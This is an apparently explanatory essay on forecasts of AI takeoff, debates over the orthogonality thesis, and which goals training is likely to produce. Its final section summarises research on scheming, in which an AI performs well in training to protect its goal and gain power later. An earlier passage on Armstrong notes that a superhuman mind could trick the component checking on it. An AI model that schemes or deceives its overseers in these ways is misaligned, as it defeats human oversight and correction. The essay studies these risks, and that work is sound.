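AI Impacts does not seem to have published a newer round, and opinions may have moved a long way in three years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that a different survey of AI researchers found in late 2026 that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress. The two surveys asked different people different questions, though, and a researcher who wants AI development to slow down doesn't necessarily expect it to speed up.

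### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, published a pilot study of a more exact claim. They asked eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site, whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it made in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

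The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both figures cover progress from new hardware as well as software. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so someone who was sure of an extreme acceleration in 2030 could have answered 1%.

The forecasters then supposed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability that the pace of progress would triple before the deadline rose to 18%, while the experts' stayed almost unchanged at 20.5%. The experts considered a tripling more likely than not only when they supposed that a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Even then, some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts' answers fit the idea that a few tasks only people can do would slow the rest of the research.

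The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

With so few participants, one person changing their mind could move a median by several points. METR treats the results as only suggestive, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. The 8% also looks low given what has happened since. Epoch AI found a speedup in index scores from April 2024, and METR found one from October 2025. Together, these give a pace between two and a half and four times that of the years before 2024. Index scores aren't effective compute, so this doesn't settle the forecast, but a threefold acceleration by the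 end of 2028 no longer seems remote.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

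In 2025 the panel considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. Critics pointed out that the institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match to reality. A panellist could answer 23% while nearly certain of that share, or while considering it only the most likely of many possible results. In either case, the answer is not a probability that the scenario will come true. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording of its report.

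Critics also objected that there was no option for less progress than the "slow" scenario, in which AI can already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so anyone expecting less could choose "slow". That is a fair reply, but calling that much progress "slow" may have nudged people towards higher expectations. In any case, the 23% doesn't measure belief in a fast takeoff, because AI could reach the rapid scenario by steady progress, or miss it in 2030 and take off a year later.

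The panel's later answers are a better guide to its views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all non-physical work better than a strong professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Someone who held both the 80% and the 25% estimates would give such AI about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). A takeoff that carried AI far beyond human researchers would very probably produce such AI soon afterwards, so this person couldn't consistently give much more than a 20% chance to a takeoff in the next decade or so.

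Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts slightly raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

### Companies and universities

People at the companies tend to expect automation much sooner. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, defined this as a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and said he had come to this view reluctantly. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30%. Neither number is the probability of a fast takeoff, because a system could build its own successor and each further improvement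 could still be harder than the last.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people about their views and the reasons for them. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the participants included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the most frequently mentioned limit, coming up in 11 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

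The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. The academics' views varied more, and several thought major obstacles remained. This split resembles the one at the CSET workshop, and the interviews suggest why it persists. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement and that they had seen one sceptical prediction after another fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there too.

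AI company employees and skeptical academics both have reasons for their opinions that have little to do with the evidence. A company can raise money more easily if investors think it is about to automate research, and its employees often own shares in it. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. An academic who dismisses the idea runs little professional risk and may not have seen the newest systems at work.

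Hype is a less convincing explanation when staff ask for restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace, which could cost the signatories' employers a great deal. Signing could still be good for a company's image, and the statement gives no probability, so it is better evidence that the signatories are sincere than that they are right. Field similarly writes in his newsletter, The Attack Surface, that companies have every incentive to exaggerate but that it is no longer safe to dismiss self-improvement as promotion.

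The division isn't absolute. Chan and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and many universities, jointly concluded that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the evidence is preliminary and mixed.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 157 did not take part. They also looked for participants by searching for papers on self-improvement and asking interviewees to suggest others. That is a sensible way to find people who have thought about the subject, but we can't infer from their answers what proportion of all AI researchers are worried. The study defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining "exponential growth", which is a weaker claim than growth that keeps accelerating.

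AI Impacts surveyed a much broader sample. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Researchers with over a thousand citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, but seniority made little difference to views on extremely bad outcomes. These checks can't show whether, within each group, people with strong opinions about the future of AI were more likely to reply.

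Small changes in how a question is asked can change forecasts greatly. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

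Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who object to the framing of AI Impacts' extinction question and to the organization's links with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. The question on the intelligence explosion has a similar weakness, since respondents read an argument for one but none against. A version that also mentioned scarce computing power or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas might well have produced lower numbers. Ten-point differences between surveys are therefore hard to interpret, and it would be unwise to treat 43% as more precise than "somewhere between unlikely and likely".

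### A record of underestimates

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that year. Suppose Maria starts with a credence of 0.9 that superforecasters are well calibrated about AI and 0.1 that they underestimate it so badly that 30% of the events they give a 2.3% chance actually happen. The gold medal is about 13 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so her credence in that hypothesis should rise to 0.59.

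That calculation is too harsh if she heard about the medal only because it was such a striking miss. A well-calibrated person who gives 2.3% to each of fifty unrelated events has a 69% chance that at least one will happen. But most of the other misses were also underestimates of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three well-known tests of AI. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though by solving five of only fifteen problems. In spring 2026 the experts predicted that AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR had already measured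 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

Enthusiasts did better. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 made by 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
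| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Predicting the results well doesn't mean these people are also right about when AI will outdo humans. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted the results no better than those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree completely about what a system with those scores could do in a laboratory. Epoch AI notes that the research problems in its table come with quick, clear feedback, unlike real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

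So forecasters' past underestimates of AI test scores are only partly relevant to takeoff. The probability of a fast takeoff by some date is the probability that AI will take over AI research in time, multiplied by the probability that progress will then accelerate enough. Past underestimates are a good reason to raise the first probability. The second depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether experiments need more computing power, and forecasters who were wrong about test scores can still be right about those. Someone who starts with 0.3 and 0.4 gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.12. If they double the first number because of the past underestimates, the result rises to 0.24, but they still put the chance of enough acceleration, once AI does the research, at 0.4.

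The surprise could still affect the second number by changing estimates of r, the returns to research effort. If forecasts were too low because software improved faster than expected for the effort put into it, r is higher than forecasters thought. But r could be the same or even lower if companies simply spent far more on computers and staff than expected, and test scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

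### How far a non-expert should defer

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended the view that when we recognise someone as an authority, their belief should replace our own reasons rather than be added to them. A patient who thinks an X-ray looks fine shouldn't average that impression with the radiologist's. This is good advice when the authorities agree and have often been right before. But experts disagree about AI takeoff, and nobody has a record of predicting takeoffs, so a non-expert has to decide whom to trust.

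Adam Elga's "equal weight view" is that if two people are equally likely to be right, neither should favour their own opinion merely because it is theirs. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Similarly, an outsider who considered METR's two groups equally reliable would end up near 14%, halfway between 20% and 8%. Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the quality of the reasoning. If one friend worked carefully and the other forgot the drinks, the evidence favours the careful one's answer, even though they usually do equally well. Non-experts would find it hard to apply this to arguments about growth models, because spotting a similar mistake there takes some of the expertise they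 lack.

Alvin Goldman has suggested that such a person can instead go by things such as the experts' track records, their interests and biases, and how many other experts agree. The number who agree matters only to the extent that they reached their opinions independently. If two researchers start, like Maria, with a credence of 0.2 in self-sustaining acceleration, and each rises to 0.43 after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, how far Maria should move depends on whether they saw the same evidence. If both saw the same laboratory announcement, the second researcher's opinion adds nothing and Maria should stop at 0.43. If each saw separate evidence, she should multiply the odds by 3 twice and arrive at 0.69, which is higher than either of them. Researchers in one company see many of the same results and discuss them with each other, and Field and colleagues' interviewees reported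 that their colleagues tended to think as they did. A thousand signatures from a few companies are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. The same applies to academics who learned their scepticism from one another.

It also helps to defer to different people on different parts of the question, because few are expert in all of it. Company researchers are best placed to judge what AI can do in their own laboratories, while economists know more about how research responds to additional workers. Someone could take Clark's 60% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, multiply it by the 2023 survey's 43% for what would follow, and get about 26%. Starting from 10% instead would give about 4%. The two parts don't fit together exactly, since the survey's argument was about all technology, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement over a takeoff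 this decade is about when AI will be able to do the research. People who differ greatly on that could still agree on how likely a fast takeoff is once it can.

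## Whether intelligence could rule out some goals

A fast takeoff would be much less alarming if every sufficiently intelligent mind had to be good, but the orthogonality thesis implies otherwise. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so the evidence consists almost entirely of arguments, and company records and surveys are of little help. A defender can refute the view that intelligence guarantees goodness with one possible superintelligence that wants only paperclips, whereas a critic of the thesis must show that no possible superintelligence could have any of a large class of goals.

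### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom relies on his definition of intelligence as skill at choosing means. This skill doesn't seem to favour one goal over another, because searching for a good plan is much the same activity whatever the plan is for. If a programmer reversed the scores that a chess program gives to positions, the program would search for ways to lose as thoroughly as it had searched for ways to win.

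But some of what an intelligent agent learns might change what it wants. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, calls this the "motivating belief objection". If certain true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have some goals and can't have others.

Bostrom's answer draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Believing that it is raining makes people take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every truth, including truths about what is good, without changing its final goals. David Chalmers contrasted this Humean view with a Kantian one, on which reason itself requires certain values, so a sufficiently rational being would come to have them.

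Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right that beliefs alone can't motivate. Even if some do, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. An agent might also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires, yet still find and carry out excellent plans. Bostrom adds that an agent could plan superbly but lack a faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.

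The appeal to overriding desires is weaker than it looks. A drug addict's craving may overpower everything else, but we can't infer that it would survive a treatment that made the addict a thousand times more intelligent. Bostrom's defence is that he needs only one possible mind in which such a desire survives.

A critic could also reject the definition of intelligence and say that a truly intelligent being judges which goals are worth pursuing. Yudkowsky replies that an agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. That seems right, but it may still be that only minds with certain goals can become that good at planning.

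*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Evolved intelligence is therefore full of values, and the paper dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic for assuming that intelligence can be separated from them. But a mind that needs some values to learn doesn't necessarily need any particular ones. As Yudkowsky points out, a paperclip maximiser has a good reason to study electromagnetism even if it isn't curious about it, because physics is useful for making paperclips.

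### Building a mind around any goal

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and each gives the claim "some mind wants this" another chance to be true. This should weaken the intuition that all minds resemble ours, but it can't establish the orthogonality thesis. If high intelligence and a particular goal can't be combined, no mind will have both, however many possible minds there are.

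In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong does better by describing how such minds could come about. The paper begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward. The formula works for any reward signal, but no computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent with similarly unlimited resources and some goal G, and asks it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue G. If the designer succeeds, a highly intelligent agent with goal G is possible, even though the designer itself could not exist.

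Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal G, this designer must fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail to build a machine with goal G even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

AIXI supports slightly less than Yudkowsky wants because, as he notes, its computable version can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to give it a goal about the number of diamonds in the world. The example of a motivated society also has a gap, because people who build paperclip factories for money want the money. Their success shows that intelligence can serve the goal of making paperclips, but not whether an intelligent mind could have that goal for its own sake.

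Armstrong tries to close the gap by putting the employer and the employee into one machine. A simple component measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the rest of the system if progress stops. As long as the rest is intelligent and wants to survive, the machine as a whole pursues G. Armstrong accepts that such controls might fail against a vastly superhuman mind, which could trick whatever was checking on it.

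His argument from oracles avoids that problem. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone connects one to an ordinary, human-level AI with goal G, the AI can ask what would follow from each available action and pick the one that best serves G, so the pair acts as a superintelligence with goal G. Someone who denies the thesis must say that nobody could ever build an oracle, or that it would refuse to help with bad goals. Either way, only systems with particular goals could make use of very accurate prediction, which is much harder to believe than that wise people tend to be kind.

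Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis could fail for machines that people build. "Convergence" means that all superintelligences end up with one of a few goals, and "incompleteness" means that there are large categories of goals that none of them can have. Convergence would have to happen even if designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it, which Armstrong considers very unlikely. His arguments against incompleteness are weaker, as he acknowledges, and incompleteness alone would make the thesis false.

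### Goals that destroy the mind that has them

Bostrom made exceptions for very simple minds and for minds that want to be stupid. He also allowed that an agent may not count as having a goal unless the goal is properly connected to how the agent makes decisions. In 2012 he called these constraints "weak". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that his later book dropped the word, and argues that the exceptions defeat the thesis because they exclude enormous regions of the space of goals and minds.

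Armstrong agrees that the thesis is false if taken literally. He mentions a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, and another that takes an agent twenty years to read each time it checks what it wants. He also mentions an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, a sentence that version could not prove. Each time the agent became more intelligent, its task would change.

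He therefore defends a narrower thesis: highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. These restrictions weaken the thesis very little. Limited memory restricts the goals of less intelligent agents, so the range of possible goals widens as intelligence rises, which gives no reason to expect all superintelligences to be good. The second restriction excludes goals such as wanting to be stupid, which aren't the goals people worry about.

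### Agents that change their own goals

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, collected four challenges to what he calls the Omohundro–Bostrom theory, which combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence. (The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described several of the convergent goals before Bostrom did.) The challenges are self-referential goals like those above, an argument from physics, the untidiness of human motives, and moral realism. Häggström judged them far from conclusive but thought they called for some humility about the theory's predictions.

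The theory implies that intelligent agents will usually protect their final goals. Yudkowsky imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill them if he took it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser deciding whether to care about ecosystems instead could judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its current goal.

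The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that goals are so stable, because learning about the world can show that a goal makes no sense. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could also turn out to make no sense. An AI that understood itself might also choose not to pursue its goal, just as people use contraceptives even though evolution built them to reproduce.

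This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give an AI humane goals, but a much smaller one for the orthogonality thesis. Tegmark says that the only goals sure to stay well defined concern physical quantities such as energy, entropy and the arrangement of particles, and that we have no reason to expect any of these goals to protect people. If he is right, a very intelligent AI may be unable to have the goals we would like it to have.

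Human motives fit the theory badly. People take up religions, lose interest in careers and change their minds about what matters. Bostrom suggests that we let our final goals drift because we don't know exactly what they are, and Häggström considers it debatable whether people have final goals at all. The philosopher Leonard Dung, who defends the thesis, answers that our real final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But people have starved themselves to death for political causes. His better answer is that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. If a superintelligence's goals were as muddled as ours, the theory would predict its behaviour poorly, though other minds with clear and fixed goals would still be possible.

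An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing that goal. For instance, it may save memory by deleting a part of the goal that will almost never matter, or other agents may reward it for wanting something else. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) focus on bargaining in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. To put numbers on one of their cases, suppose that an AI will make 100 paperclips if Alice helps it and 10 if she doesn't, and that it promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 20. Once she has helped, it would end up with more paperclips by breaking its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the AI makes 10. If it first rewrites its goals so that it hates breaking promises, and lets her inspect the change, she helps and it ends up with 80.

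An AI has this reason to change only if it cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else could ignore how others would treat it. Among many closely matched competitors, each might give up more and more of its original goal to survive, until they all wanted nearly the same thing. Miller and colleagues present their cases as counterexamples to the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept that nearly every goal is compatible with nearly every level of intelligence in some environment, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires.

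### The argument from moral truth

Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is the only challenge Häggström (2021) discusses that could show that intelligence guarantees good goals, and it can't do so alone. A critic must also show that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover these truths and that discovering them would compel it to act on them. Häggström calls the three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order. His paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to two philosophers who think the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

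He shows why all three are necessary using the example of an AI whose only goal is to win at Go. It could easily work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, but it has no more reason to care than an atheist has to worry about breaking the Sabbath. Even if the commandments were objectively true, the AI would have to discover this and be motivated by it.

Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays tests whether a goal can be irrational in itself. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit stipulated that he makes no factual mistake. He knows that the pain will be just as bad, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Most people still feel that he is irrational. If they are right, a desire can be mistaken even when it involves no false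 belief, and a realist can add that wanting paperclips above everything else is mistaken in the same way.

He seems irrational, though, partly because his preferences conflict over time. When Tuesday comes, he cares about pain as much as anyone. On Monday he would pay a dollar to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay much more to move it back, ending up with the same operation and less money. A more intelligent man with the same preferences would foresee this and sign a contract on Monday for the Tuesday operation that he couldn't cancel. His intelligence would help him act on the strange preference without removing it. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this conflict, because its goal stays the same over time.

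So the case may well show that some goals are irrational in a broad sense, and it is decent evidence for realism about reasons. But it doesn't support the idea that skill at planning would remove such goals.

Moral realists often compare moral truths with mathematical ones. An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. If it can reach these truths by thinking, without detecting them with an instrument, it may be able to reach moral truths the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a related doubt about the paperclip maximiser of the standard story, which understands moral philosophy better than any human so that it can deceive us more effectively, yet never uses that understanding to question its goal. Aaronson accepts that such a mind is possible but denies that this is trivial.

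The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because denying a theorem usually leads to a contradiction, whereas a terrible moral view may be consistent. If reasoning mainly removes inconsistencies, two agents that started from different moral assumptions could each reason flawlessly and never agree. Realists can answer that reasoning sometimes also brings insight, as when people realised that their disgust at a harmless practice was no reason to forbid it. But those people already cared about harm, and it is much less clear whether a mind that had only ever cared about paperclips would have the same insight.

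Häggström points out that greater intelligence makes it easier to discover what is true and harder to believe what is false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If there are no moral truths, a more intelligent AI should therefore be less likely to be talked into believing in them.

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right must have some motivation to do it. If that is true of every possible mind, a superintelligence that judged killing wrong would have some motivation not to kill. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that internalism offers much less protection than it seems to.

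His argument relies on amoralists, people who understand morality very well and are completely unmoved by it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists don't usually deny that somebody could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no urge to behave well. But a strong internalist has to say that when an amoralist calls murder wrong, they aren't making a genuine moral judgement, and are perhaps only reporting what other people call wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

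A moral realist could reply that a superintelligence surpasses people at everything, so it would also have the genuine moral concepts that the amoralist lacks. This may be the best answer available, but it treats caring about morality as part of understanding it. A machine without that understanding could still predict every word that moral philosophers would say and be just as good at physics, strategy and deception, so it would be equally dangerous to anyone in its way whether or not it counted as a superintelligence.

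Many internalists also hold weaker views. Some say moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which a machine might not be. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. Someone can sincerely believe he ought to give his savings to charity, feel motivated to do it, and still spend the money on a boat. Internalism would rule out a paperclip maximiser only if every sufficiently intelligent mind had the moral motive and that motive always outweighed the others.

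*Against Coercion* (2026) contains a more hopeful version of the argument, which holds that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objectively correct values whether or not its designers want it to. This depends heavily on what "genuine moral agent" means. The same paper notes that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, so being a moral agent can't by itself guarantee good conduct.

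The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He points out that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, it might be hard to remove the moral ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that being able to recognise what is right is different from wanting to do it. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral, so his suggestion is about which minds are likely.

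### How probable is the argument?

To estimate how likely the thesis is to fail by this route, we can multiply the probabilities of the three premises, provided that each one assumes the ones before it. Suppose that a reader gives 0.6 to moral realism. If realism is true, she gives 0.5 to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind could find the moral truths by reasoning. If that is true too, she gives 0.2 to the claim that finding them would make any possible mind act on them. Then

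0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06.

| Realism | Access by reason | Motivation in any mind | Probability that the thesis fails this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

Even if she became certain of realism and of access by reason, the result could not exceed 0.2. So a person can be fully convinced of moral realism and still think the orthogonality thesis is probably true. Someone who gives realism 0.85 and thinks the thesis has a 50% chance of being false must give the other two premises about 0.77 each, which is a lot of confidence to have in a claim about every possible mind.

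The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Dung cites, helps somewhat with two of the numbers. Among metaethicists, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45% for its rival, externalism. The survey had no question about access. Dung says that moral scepticism, the view that we can't know moral truths, plays only a minor role in current debates. But a philosopher who thinks people know right from wrong partly through their feelings could reject scepticism and still doubt that a machine without feelings would learn moral truths.

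If we put the survey figures straight into the calculation and keep 0.5 for access, we get

0.65 × 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 0.13.

This is probably too high, partly because a share of philosophers isn't a credence. If the 65% who favor realism each gave it 0.55 and everyone else gave it 0.2, the average credence would be only 0.43. Realists are also more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. If the same people answered both questions, the published totals are consistent with anywhere from about 10% to 63% of realists being internalists. Dung's remark suggests that the share is below the 41% for all philosophers.

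The bigger problem is that the survey's internalism is much weaker than the premise. Perhaps half of the 0.3 probability for internalism given realism belongs to versions that cover every mind, however abnormal, which leaves 0.15. If the chance that the moral motive would then always outweigh every other desire is one in five, the figure falls to 0.03, and the whole product to 0.009. These last steps are guesses, but they show that 0.2 is already generous to the critic. Reasonable people might put realism anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a threefold range, but their figures for the motivation premise could differ by a factor of twenty or more.

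### If the thesis is false

The thesis could fail in other ways, and some of them would make AI more dangerous. Yudkowsky reports, perhaps not in Paul Christiano's exact words, that Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can stay stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. Goals that are friendly to people might be among the unstable ones. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an AI's goal might drift until it reached one of a moderate number of stable goals. Designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they could still try to start an AI close to a good stable goal.

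Even if the argument from moral truth succeeds, we might not be safe, because our safety would depend on what the moral truth is. Bostrom considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, in which case the right thing to do is produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that had to act rightly would then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to produce pleasure. But people could build an AI that honoured this compromise only if a superintelligence can have a goal that falls short of the moral truth.

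## Which goals training is likely to produce

Companies train AI models on particular data for particular purposes and keep the ones that do what customers want, so an AI's goals are not drawn at random from all the goals a mind could have. Even someone almost certain that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips still has to ask how likely training is to produce one that does.

### From possible to likely

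A programmer can write a chess program that tries to lose, but nearly every chess program tries to win because that is what people want. The same could be true of AI systems in general. If systems that people find acceptable are about as easy to build as any others, most developers will build those, and few of the strange minds that the orthogonality thesis allows will be built.

Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.95 to the claim that a superintelligence could have goals dangerous to people. Given that it could, she assigns 0.1 to the claim that training will produce such goals in the first superintelligence. Her probability that the first superintelligence will have dangerous goals is then 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. A proof of the orthogonality thesis would raise this only to 0.1. Evidence about training that moved her 0.1 to 0.5 would raise it from 0.095 to 0.475.

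People often move from the first claim to the second without noticing. Stuart Armstrong's paper on the thesis argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, then says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He probably meant that few combinations are impossible, but readers can easily take him to mean that an intelligent system is about as likely to have one goal as another. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes the takeover scenario associated with Nick Bostrom's book and adds that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Bostrom's thesis, which is only about what is possible. The name "orthogonality" makes the two claims easier to confuse because it suggests uncorrelated variables.

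### The counting argument

The usual argument that an AI is likely to have dangerous goals, and not just that it could, relies on counting possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a typical version, in which only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so an AI will probably end up with some other goal unless we have good reason to think that training favours the compatible ones.

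*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) developed a more careful version of this argument about "scheming", which is performing well in training as a way to gain power later. An AI that wanted to make paperclips, count sand or prove theorems, and that understood its situation, might behave perfectly in training so that its developers would leave its goal alone and release it. A much wider range of goals would therefore lead to good performance through scheming than through honest behaviour. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

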